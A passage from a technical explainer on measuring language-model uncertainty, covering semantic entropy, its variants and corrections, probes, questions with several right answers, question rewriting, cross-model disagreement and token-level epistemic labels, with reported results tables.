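The *Nature* paper provides stronger evidence. In it, Farquhar and colleagues focus on what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

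The researchers tested six models on 400 questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, Google queries, biomedicine and school mathematics. They withheld any supporting passages. Each model answered each question in a full sentence, ten times at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty and once at 0.1 for grading. GPT-3.5 tested for entailment, and GPT-4 compared the graded answer with a reference.

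| Score | Mean AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Length-adjusted entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Grouping by meaning raised the AUROC by about 0.10 here, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 in the earlier paper. The larger gain is probably due in part to the answers being full sentences, which can vary in wording much more than short phrases. The test somewhat understates how well the method detects confabulations, because the wrong answers included errors that a model repeats every time, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

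### Checking the claims in a biography

A paragraph contains many claims, and two paragraphs almost never agree on all of them. Generating each sentence again does not help much, because the new sentence may describe a person's family when the old one described their job. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim into questions.

They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. GPT-4 then split the biographies into 150 factual claims, and the researchers found by hand that 45 were false. For each claim:

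1. A language model writes six questions that the claim might answer, without giving away the specific facts in it.
2. GPT-4 answers each question three times, as briefly as possible, with the preceding part of the biography as context.
3. The software clusters the three answers together with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
4. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

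Suppose a biography says someone trained as a chemist, and the three new answers to one question are "chemist", "chemist" and "physicist". Including the original claim, three of the four items agree, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. If all four differed, the entropy would be ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

GPT-4 often declined to answer in this setting, so the researchers set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available". They also loosened the entailment test, only here, so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

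The resulting score separated false claims from true ones better than two methods that asked GPT-4 whether each claim was true. But the sample was small, and one of these methods did slightly better once the system had rejected the 20% of claims that looked most doubtful. Most errors came from badly targeted questions, some of which missed obvious aspects of the claim. The procedure also requires 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole set, before any comparisons. For an ordinary short question, OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation in total as a single answer.

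### When no two answers match

Longer answers are less likely to entail each other. If ten samples form ten clusters, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether the answers differ in a minor detail or have nothing in common. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman found this problem even with quite short answers (*Beyond Semantic Entropy*, 2025). Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.1 words per answer, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B, and the number of clusters rose with answer length.

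They replaced the clusters with a similarity score f for every pair of answers:

U = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp( f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / λ )

The inner sum is large when answer aᵢ has close neighbours, so isolated answers raise U. The constant λ sets how much the closest neighbours dominate the sum. Discrete semantic entropy is a special case in which f is λ ln(1/M) for two answers in the same cluster and minus infinity otherwise, so the inner sum equals the share of samples in aᵢ's cluster.

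Across five question sets, this raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.80 to 0.84 for Phi-3-mini. The gain for Llama 2 7B, which gives shorter answers, was only 0.01.

But the similarity score behind these results, ROUGE-L, measures shared words in the same order, and semantic entropy was supposed to ignore wording. "Mrs Dalloway came out in 1925" and "Mrs Dalloway came out in 1927" share five of six words and score 0.83. The first sentence and "It was 1925" score only 0.22, although they give the same year. With two samples and λ = 1, the formula therefore assigns more uncertainty to the harmless difference in wording (U = −1.38) than to the disagreement about the year (U = −1.61).

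Nguyen and colleagues also tried similarity scores based on entailment and on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). ROUGE-L did best or tied for best on summaries and translations, but it may have had an unfair advantage because most of their measures of correctness also counted shared words.

Other methods keep the clusters but form them differently. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, so it needs no entailment classifier. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) also lets an answer belong partly to several clusters. If some answers are 1925, others are 1926 and one is "the mid-1920s", the vague answer can count as half a sample in each year's cluster.

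These graded methods do not force every borderline answer into one group. However, users must still choose the similarity score and how close two answers must be to count together, and these choices are harder to inspect than a list of clusters. The exact split into meaning and wording also no longer applies, because it requires each string to belong to exactly one cluster.

### Answers of differing precision

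Suppose three samples name a monarch as "Queen Elizabeth", "Queen Elizabeth I" and "Queen Elizabeth II". Each numbered name entails "Queen Elizabeth", which entails neither of them. The strict two-way test therefore puts each name in its own cluster, giving an entropy of 1.10 nats. But if the question is about the 1960s, "Queen Elizabeth" and "Queen Elizabeth II" refer to the same person.

In a real case from the *Nature* paper, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The clustering separated these answers, so the method wrongly predicted a confabulation. OATML describes the opposite mistake, in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, although only "brain" was right.

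The looser test from the biographies helps with dates, but with the three queens its result depends on the order of the samples. If "Queen Elizabeth" comes first, both numbered names match it, and the entropy is zero even though the samples name two different people. If "Queen Elizabeth I" comes first and "Queen Elizabeth II" second, they contradict each other and form two clusters. The plain name then joins the first cluster, and the entropy is 0.64.

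Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine several tests in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*. Their software first merges identical answers, then those with very similar embeddings, and then uses entailment and contradiction scores. Finally, it rechecks borderline pairs and changes the clusters if this makes them more coherent. The researchers also sampled answers to three paraphrases of each question. The table gives AUROCs for 500 questions from each dataset. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, which the model may or may not receive.

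| Questions and model | Semantic entropy | With combined clustering | With paraphrases as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.828 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 14B | 0.817 | 0.833 | 0.887 |
| SQuAD without passages, Llama 3 8B | 0.766 | 0.800 | 0.806 |
| SQuAD without passages, Qwen3 14B | 0.669 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| SQuAD with passages, Llama 3 8B | 0.614 | 0.730 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD with passages, Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.706 | 0.705 |

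Better clustering helped in every row of the table. Tong and colleagues credit it with most of the improvement, although the paraphrases added more than the clustering did for Qwen when it had no passages. Without the better clustering, paraphrases lowered the AUROC in three of the six settings.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, keep the direction of entailment instead of forcing a yes-or-no decision. They connect the answers in a network, with a separate weight for how strongly each entails the other, and remove the weak links. They then arrange the answers into a tree of groups and subgroups. The score measures how much information it takes to describe a random walk through the network using this tree. Answers that form a neat hierarchy, such as a general answer and several more precise versions of it, score lower than unrelated ones. The method outperformed semantic entropy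 and other baselines across 29 combinations of models and datasets.

For long answers, Zhao and colleagues link each claim to the sampled answers that support it, and treat well-connected claims as more certain. This method may rate a true detail as too uncertain if the model has learned it but seldom includes it in answers. The biography procedure avoids this with a direct question about each claim.

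### Meanings that never turned up

Ten samples can easily miss an answer. In the Paris example, the chance that "London" never appears in ten draws is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. When that happens, the discrete version gives an entropy of zero instead of the true 0.33.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the discrete version underestimates semantic entropy on average at typical sample sizes. Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If many meanings appear only once in the samples, more are probably missing. With k meanings observed, of which f₁ appear exactly once, the estimated coverage C and total number of meanings S are

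C = 1 − f₁ / M and S = k / C

Suppose ten samples date a novel to 1925 six times, 1926 twice, and 1923 and 1927 once each. Then k is 4 and f₁ is 2, so C is 0.8 and S is 5, which suggests that one meaning is missing. The corrected entropy uses these figures, with pᵢ for each meaning's share of the samples:

H = −Σ C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C pᵢ)^M]

Multiplying by C leaves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability C pᵢ appears at least once in M samples. Dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight, to make up for similarly rare ones that did not appear. In the example, the entropy rises from 1.09 to 1.42 nats.

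The formula for C fails when all the answers differ, because coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore make a second estimate of S from the entailment probabilities between answers. They use only this estimate when all the answers differ, and otherwise take the larger of the two. They compared ten-sample estimates with semantic entropy computed from 100 samples and the model's own probabilities. Their correction had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80.

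The ordinary version of semantic entropy, which uses string probabilities, also gives estimates that are too low, but the probabilities can show that the samples are missing some strings. If the samples contain only "Paris" and "It's Paris", their probabilities add up to 0.9, so the other 0.1 must belong to other strings. Step 5 discards this information when it divides by the total. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences*, argue that uncertainty estimates should include the probability of unobserved strings.

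*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a review of uncertainty methods, describes two other approaches. Aichberger and colleagues steer the model towards answers with different meanings as it generates them. This should reveal rare meanings sooner, but the samples no longer appear at the model's usual frequencies, so simple counts would be misleading. Cao and colleagues turn the clusters into options in a multiple-choice question and measure the probability the model assigns to each. This removes differences in wording from the final measurement, but the options still include only meanings that appeared in the samples.

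McCabe and colleagues also found that the estimated number of meanings alone predicted errors better than semantic entropy did. They caution that all these scores measure diversity of meaning, which does not always indicate an error.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one answer

Semantic entropy probes avoid most of the computation that sampling requires. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. To train one, researchers first run the full sampling procedure on many questions. They then fit the probe to predict the resulting semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. This training does not require knowing the right answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer and no clustering.

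*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that probes trained to predict semantic entropy generalise better than probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which uses semantic entropy probes to check answers based on retrieved documents, reports that they reduce computation by two orders of magnitude but lose about 10% of precision.

Probes require access to the model's internals, which companies often do not provide. They may also learn the mistakes of the clustering that produced their training data. A probe also gives only a score, with no alternative answers to examine. If the full procedure gives a high score to a request for a Woolf novel, a reader can check the clusters and see that every title is correct. With only a probe's high score, the reader could not tell whether the model knew several of Woolf's novels or was inventing titles.

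## Telling several right answers from ignorance

The fire triangle is a diagram of the three things a fire needs. When someone asks a model to name one of them, it may answer "heat" in some samples, "fuel" in others and "oxygen" in the rest. All three answers are right, but they mean different things, so grouping by meaning puts them in three clusters. Semantic entropy is then as high as if the model had been guessing.

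In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain why entropy over meanings works when a question has one right answer and fails when it has several. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with a reference distribution over meanings, p*. As before, the entropy of p* represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the KL divergence between p* and p represents epistemic uncertainty.

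### When only one answer is right

If a question has a single right answer y*, p* gives it a probability of 1. The entropy of p* is then zero, and the KL divergence is −ln p(y*), which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems about this case.

The first theorem is that high entropy guarantees a high KL divergence. A model that spreads its probability widely can't have put much on any one answer, including the right one. For K possible answers and any entropy threshold δ,

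if H(p) ≥ δ, then KL(p* ‖ p) ≥ −ln α

Here α is the highest probability that one answer can have when the entropy is at least δ. It is the solution, between 1/K and 1, of

−α ln α − (1 − α) ln[(1 − α) / (K − 1)] = δ

With three possible answers and an entropy of at least 1 nat, no answer can have a probability above 0.55, so the KL divergence is at least 0.60 nats.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confident and wrong. But confident errors are costly. A model that puts 95% on a wrong answer has at most 5% left for the right one, so its KL divergence is at least 3.00 nats. If its average KL divergence over many questions is low, it can't make this mistake often. The second theorem expresses this as a probability, for δ up to ln 2:

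P( KL ≤ −ln γ | H(p) ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − L / [ −ln(1 − γ) × P(H(p) ≤ δ) ]

L is the average KL divergence over all questions, and γ is the lowest probability the top answer can have when the entropy is at most δ. When δ is 0.20, γ is 0.95. If L is 0.3 nats and 60% of the questions have an entropy of at most 0.20, then at least 83% of those questions have a KL divergence of at most 0.05. If only 10% of the questions had such low entropy, the guaranteed share would fall to about zero.

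The second guarantee is also useless on questions where L is high. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, which models pick up from their training text and repeat with confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a mean semantic entropy of 0.12 for models' wrong answers on it and 0.06 for their right ones. The gap was so small that semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.58, while classifiers trained on the models' hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.92. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that models repeat in every sample are wrong.

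### Why the link breaks

The table compares two models on four questions about the fire triangle. One model gives heat, fuel and oxygen similar probabilities (0.35, 0.36, 0.29), and the other puts nearly all its probability on heat (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). For the request to name any component, Tomov and colleagues estimate p* as (0.35, 0.36, 0.29).

| Question | Model | Entropy of p | KL divergence |
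|---|---|---|---|
| Which component does smothering a fire remove? (oxygen) | Spread out | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Which component does water mainly remove? (heat) | Nearly always "heat" | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Name one component | Spread out | 1.09 | 0 |
| Name one component | Nearly always "heat" | 0.11 | 1.91 |

In the first two rows, where only one answer is right, the higher entropy goes with the higher KL divergence. In the last two, the order is reversed.

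Other scores computed from p alone have the same problem. Tomov and colleagues prove this by comparing two references for the same p, which can be any distribution. If p* equals p, the KL divergence is zero. If p* instead puts all its probability on the answer least likely under p, the KL divergence is −ln of that answer's probability under p, or 4.61 nats for the model that nearly always says "heat". The score is the same in both cases because p is the same. More samples and better clustering would give a more accurate estimate of p, but they can't show which reference applies.

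The difficulty comes from not knowing how many answers are right, and how the reference weights them. Suppose someone knew that p* was uniform over K answers. The KL divergence would then follow directly from the model's probabilities:

KL(p* ‖ p) = −ln K − (1/K) Σ ln p(y)

In that case, low entropy would indicate a poor match, and high entropy would be a good sign.

The wording of a question sometimes indicates whether it has several right answers. "In what year" usually calls for one answer, while "name one" suggests several. But "Who is the founder of Apple?" sounds as if it has one right answer, even though Steve Jobs was one of several founders.

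### Testing the scores on questions with several answers

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed an estimate of p* for each one. They started from two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, which list several answers per question, and counted how often English Wikipedia states each answer:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the question to request one answer and picks out a keyword.
2. A search of 65 million short passages finds those that contain both the keyword and a listed answer.
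3. Gemma 3 12B checks whether each passage states the fact. For example, "Steve Jobs was the CEO of Apple" contains both names but doesn't say that he founded the company.
4. Each answer's share of the remaining passages becomes its probability in p*.

For the fire triangle, this gave 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, it gave 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so p* is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. The researchers dropped questions for which any listed answer had no passages, which left 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They call these versions MAQA* and AmbigQA*. The average entropy of p* is 1.11 nats in MAQA* and 0.64 in AmbigQA*.

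They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. They drew 30 answers per question to estimate p. They evaluated each score by its concordance, the probability that the question with the higher score in a pair also has the higher KL divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
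| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| One minus the probability of the likeliest string | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR, which uses graded similarity between answers | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting, which adds a wrong answer to the prompt | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
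| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information across the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every score did worse on the two datasets whose questions have several right answers than on TriviaQA. The theorems don't cover the two probes, which use hidden states instead of p, so the probes' failure is only an experimental result. Other training methods might find a signal that these probes missed.

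The contrast was sharper in larger models. Between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models have often learned none of the right answers and produce arbitrary ones, so their high entropy often does indicate ignorance. A larger model more often spreads its probability over several right answers. A method that appears to handle several right answers when tested on a small model may therefore fail on a better one.

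The results on AmbigQA* are better when the task is only to separate questions with a KL divergence above ln 2 from the rest. On this task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.75 for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 0.56 on MAQA* and 0.93 on TriviaQA. Tomov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the many AmbigQA* questions for which p* strongly favours one answer. All the scores performed worse as the entropy of p* rose, and on the most ambiguous questions many ranked the KL divergences in roughly the wrong order.

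### A model that always says "heat"

A model that always answers "heat" is never wrong, yet this test classes it as ignorant. To avoid an infinite KL divergence, Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to any right answer that never appears in the samples. The model's KL divergence is then about 1.90 nats, the same as for a model that gives heat, fuel and oxygen 5% each and wrong answers the other 85%.

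The KL divergence also depends heavily on the choice of 0.01. With 0.001, it would be 3.40 for the model that always outputs "heat". The substitution also affects models that vary their answers, because an answer with a true probability of 5% has about a 21% chance of never appearing in 30 samples.

Tomov and colleagues defend their reference by arguing that language models learn to reproduce their training text. An ideal model with unlimited data would match the frequencies in that text and have no epistemic uncertainty, so they use those frequencies as the target. They cite earlier findings that models answer more accurately about facts that appear often, and that the probabilities of factual answers correlate with how often the facts appear. In their own data, the KL divergence fell as the number of mentions rose.

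To check whether the counts depended on the source, they also used two other collections of training text, RedPajama and the Pile, and got similar reference distributions and test results. When they allowed for error in p* itself, the scores did even worse. Noise in the Wikipedia counts is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, but all these checks still use frequency of mention as the standard.

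That standard suits measuring how well a model has learned the distribution of its training text, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a user should trust an answer. Tomov and colleagues mention drugs for type 2 diabetes, where metformin may appear in more passages than sulfonylureas, but that count doesn't show how often each drug is the right choice for a patient. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach the Wikipedia frequencies with unlimited data. If the list of right answers is incomplete, the method also treats the missing ones as errors.

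For a user who counts all the right answers as one outcome, the KL divergence is −ln of their combined probability, which is zero for the model that always says "heat". The argument behind the second theorem then applies again, so a confident answer is probably right if the model gives right answers high probability on average. High entropy remains uninformative because the probability may be spread over right answers or wrong ones, so the main danger for this user is false alarms.

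Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used this more lenient standard in *Why Don't You Know?*. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. To create a question of the second type, for example, they changed a request for both main factions in the English Civil War to "Name one of the two main factions". They measured how much accuracy improved when a system discarded the answers with the highest uncertainty scores.

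The best methods for questions with a single answer combined agreement between samples with token probabilities. On questions with several right answers, simpler measures based only on probabilities, such as the average entropy of the next-token distributions, could do better. Methods that compare samples struggled to tell varied right answers from varied wrong ones. No method was best on both kinds of question, so at least part of the problem remains even when any right answer is accepted.

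### Rewriting an unclear question

A system can gain information that p alone does not contain by changing the question. Hou and colleagues' method, input-clarification ensembling, has a language model write several clearer versions of the user's question and samples answers to each. With C for the version, the total entropy splits into two parts:

H(answer) = E_C[H(answer | C)] + I(answer; C)

total = variation within versions + variation between versions

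*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could be about a team or a player. If the model always answers "the New York Yankees" to the first version and "Yogi Berra" to the second, there is no variation within versions, and the variation between them is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the model instead split its probability evenly between two teams in one version and two players in the other, the total would be 1.39 nats, with 0.69 within versions and 0.69 between them.

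Comparing answers to rewritten versions of a question is useful because a model may settle on one reading without mentioning the others. Goloburda and colleagues found that models given a vague question overwhelmingly chose an arbitrary interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. Sampling the original question may then produce the same answer every time, while the rewritten versions produce answers based on the other readings.

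Walha and colleagues replace the clusters in this method with graded similarities, in what they call a spectral decomposition. They convert each answer into an embedding and compute a similarity for every pair, with 1 for identical answers. They put these similarities in a square table, divide it by the number of answers, and compute its eigenvalues λ, a set of numbers that here add up to 1. The entropy is

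H = −Σ λ ln λ

They compute this once for all the answers together and once for each version. The average over the versions measures the variation within versions, and the total minus that average measures the variation between versions.

If every answer is identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. In the baseball example, with equal numbers of answers to both versions and a similarity s between "the New York Yankees" and "Yogi Berra", the two nonzero eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 nats if s is 0, the same as with two clusters, and falls to 0.56 nats if s is 0.5, so similar answers add less uncertainty than unrelated ones.

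Walha and colleagues tested how well the variation between versions picks out ambiguous inputs. GPT-4o wrote up to ten versions of each input, and the tested model answered each version ten times. The table gives AUROCs for 200 questions from AmbigQA and for AmbigInst, a synthetic set of instructions.

| Score | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick |
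|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of the original input | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Between versions, with clusters | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Between versions, spectral | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Rewriting improved the results in every column, but they were still modest on real questions. The spectral version had a clear advantage on synthetic instructions, but its advantage with Llama 4 on AmbigQA was less than 0.01.

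Walha and colleagues found that total uncertainty predicted errors on TriviaQA with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.85, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for semantic entropy, but their method could use up to 100 answers per question, while semantic entropy used ten. They did not separately test the variation within versions as a measure of ignorance.

Rewriting a question to clarify it helps when the question is unclear, but not when a clear question has several right answers. "Name one component of the fire triangle" is already clear, so faithful rewrites would all mean the same thing. A model that knows all three components would still vary its answers to each version, and the method would label the resulting entropy of about 1.1 nats epistemic. Narrowing the question to the component removed by smothering would eliminate the variation, but it would change the question. The result also depends on the language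 model that writes the versions, because any reading it omits adds nothing to the variation between them.

### Asking for every answer

A clear question with several right answers often has only one if it is reworded to ask for all of them. For example, the only complete answer to "What are the three components of the fire triangle?" is the set of heat, fuel and oxygen. If the software ignores the order of the items, a model that knows the set has zero entropy, and the first theorem applies again. High entropy over complete sets would then indicate ignorance.

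Asking for all three components also helps with the model that always answers "heat". If it lists all three, its repeated answer was only a preference. If it keeps naming heat but its guesses for the other two vary, it has learned only part of the answer. Sampling the original question could not distinguish these cases.

Several right answers are harder to tell from ignorance when a question calls for a long or open-ended list. When someone asks for animals that live in deserts, two samples may name different animals even if the model knows them all. Comparing whole lists would mistake this variation for ignorance. A system could instead count how often each item appears, but a right answer may be rare just because the model usually mentions others first.

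Another option is to ask the model a separate yes-or-no question about each answer. Goloburda and colleagues cite a finding from the MAQA paper that the probability of a model's top answer falls as the number of right answers grows, while the combined probability of the right answers stays about the same. A low probability for "heat" is therefore partly due to competition from "fuel" and "oxygen". Separate questions avoid this competition, because the model can give all three answers a high probability of being right.

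*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a related check, which asks a model whether its earlier answer is correct and includes a set of candidate answers in the prompt for comparison. This may help when the model would otherwise reject "heat" in favor of "oxygen". But the model is still judging its own knowledge, so it may readily approve a misconception it stated earlier.

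Asking for a list of answers is less reliable when the question is ambiguous. A request for every answer to the World Series question might produce both the Yankees and Berra, but a model that interprets the question as being about teams will give only one answer and may appear certain. Asking for the possible readings first would combine listing answers with rewriting the question.

### Comparing several models

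Different models may make different mistakes, so comparing them can reveal a confident error that one model repeats. Suppose one model always outputs 1927 as the publication year of *Mrs Dalloway*, while two others always output 1925. The uncertainty shows up only when the models are compared, because the first model's samples all agree. In tests by Tomov and colleagues, mutual information across three different models worked well on TriviaQA, unlike Taparia and colleagues' comparison of five versions of the same model.

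*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that different models disagreed more on incorrect answers precisely when a single model's samples varied little. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, an earlier version of this work, compares a small group of models of similar size. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the gap between how similar answers are within each model and how similar they are across models. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with models whose probabilities and internals are private.

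Subtracting the similarity across models from the similarity within each model helps when a question has several right answers. Suppose three models each spread their answers evenly over heat, fuel and oxygen, and similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 1/3 both within and across models, so the difference correctly gives zero epistemic uncertainty even though the answers vary.

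Comparing similarity within and across models fails when each model favours a different right answer. If one model always outputs "heat", another "fuel" and the third "oxygen", the similarity is 1 within models and 0 across them, which is the largest possible gap, although every answer is right. The mutual information is also at its maximum for three answers, 1.10 nats. Yet the average distribution of the three models gives each answer a probability of one third and has a KL divergence of less than 0.01 from the Wikipedia reference.

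This example illustrates another impossibility result from Tomov and colleagues. Whatever the mutual information, p* may equal the average prediction, which makes the KL divergence zero. The problem is likely to arise in practice, because they found that instruction-trained models had near-zero entropy on most questions, including many with several right answers. Such models can easily put most of their probability on different answers to the same question.

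Comparing models is therefore most useful when a clear question has one right answer and the models have different gaps in their knowledge. It cannot by itself distinguish several right answers from several mistakes, or show that the models interpreted an unclear question differently. It also misses misconceptions that all the models learned. When models disagree, a system can ask each one whether the others' answers are also right. Models that have learned the fire triangle should accept all three components, and a model that confidently dates *Mrs Dalloway* to 1925 should reject 1927.

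## Marking which tokens carry wording and which carry facts

Comparing whole answers requires several samples, and the score does not show which words are in doubt. A token-level method needs only one answer, and could mark the year in a sentence while ignoring the verb. But as the examples of "Finland" and "lakes" showed, it needs information beyond the next-token probabilities, such as the predictions of a larger model or the meanings of the competing tokens.

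### Using a larger model as the reference

Ahdritz and colleagues use a larger model in place of the reference distribution p*, assuming that larger models trained with more computation come closer to the true distribution of text. They give the same prefix to a small model and a much larger one, and compare the entropies of the two next-token distributions. If the small model's entropy is high and the large model's is near zero, they call the small model's uncertainty epistemic, because the token was knowable. If both entropies are high, they call it "aleatoric-like".

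Suppose a small model has an entropy of 2.5 bits after both "Vänern is the largest lake in" and "Vänern is". If the larger model has an entropy of 0.1 bits after the first prefix and 2.5 bits after the second, the first position gets the epistemic label and the second gets the aleatoric-like one.

As an example, Ahdritz and colleagues took a Wikipedia passage about the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and compared LLaMA models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. They marked in red the tokens where the two models' entropy differed most, by more than 2 bits. They also printed the small model's top three guesses for each of these tokens. Some of these guesses are only pieces of words.

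| Marked word, in context | Small model's top guesses |
|---|---|
| supervised by **Max** Born | Max, Arnold, Albert |
| He was on the **point** of questioning me | ver, fac, br |
| a famous paper on the **Born**–Oppenheimer approximation | quantum, theory, electron |
| which **separates** nuclear motion from electronic motion | is, was, describes |
| to **simplify** calculations | a, an, first |

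Two of these words, the first name of Oppenheimer's supervisor and the name of the approximation, are plainly facts. The small model's first guess for the supervisor was right, so a mark indicates doubt, not necessarily an error. "Point" comes from a quotation, so although "on the verge" would mean the same, only one wording matches what the speaker reportedly said.

"Separates" and "simplify" look more like free choices of wording. The difference in entropy can be large even when both kinds of uncertainty are present, so the colouring is less strict than the epistemic label, which requires the larger model to be nearly certain. The larger model may also have memorized the passage better, since the LLaMA training data included Wikipedia.

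### Predicting the label from the small model alone

Running a larger model beside the small one would defeat the purpose of using the small one. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the label from the small model's hidden states. The larger model supplies the labels during training and is not needed afterwards. To limit memorisation, they drew the main training text from 71,586 Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training data ended.

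A probe could have scored well by learning one of two shortcuts. First, the small model's entropy predicts the larger model's fairly well. The researchers removed most of this advantage by training each probe only on tokens where the small model's entropy fell within a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits. Second, the preceding token helps predict the label. For example, almost anything can follow a full stop. For each preceding token, they discarded examples at random until both labels were equally common.

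They also made the task easier by dropping the unclear cases. They labelled a token epistemic if the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, aleatoric-like if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's, and left out everything in between. The table gives AUROCs for linear probes on LLaMA 7B in the 2–3 bit band. They trained the probes only on the Wikipedia articles. The baseline uses the best possible cut-off on the small model's entropy.

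| Test text | Probe, 30B labels | Probe, 65B labels | Baseline, 30B labels | Baseline, 65B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Fine-tuning the small model's output layer on the larger model's predictions raised the Wikipedia baselines only to 0.63 and 0.66. The probes succeeded on code and multilingual text, which suggests that they learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia prose. Transfer was weaker for the smaller Pythia 1.4B, where a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 on Wikipedia to 0.67 on code.

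A detector used in practice must also classify the unclear tokens. When Ahdritz and colleagues added these tokens back and set the threshold at 1 bit, the linear probe's accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from 85% to about 75%, with an AUROC of 0.83. Near the threshold, its accuracy was only about 50%. Changing the threshold to 0.5 or 0.2 bits made little difference.

All these test sets contain equal numbers of both labels, unlike ordinary text. On realistic data, the tokens that the probes marked as epistemic mostly were, but the probes missed too many epistemic tokens for practical use. The results date from 2024 and the models from 2023. The probes worked about as well on the chat version of Llama 2 7B (0.90), which is some evidence that they still work after a model is trained to follow instructions.

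### When the larger model is a poor guide

The larger model lacks some facts too. If both models lack an obscure birth year, both will spread their probability over several years, and the label will be aleatoric-like. A probe trained on such examples learns to treat missing knowledge as free choice. Ahdritz and colleagues describe the aleatoric-like class as a catch-all that also includes positions where both models lack knowledge or where both kinds of uncertainty are mixed.

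Memorised text causes the opposite mistake. A larger model that has memorised a poem assigns a probability near 1 to every word, even words that a reader could not have predicted from general knowledge, so the small model's uncertainty looks epistemic. Nothing in the small model indicates which passages the larger one has memorised, so these labels are noise to the probe.

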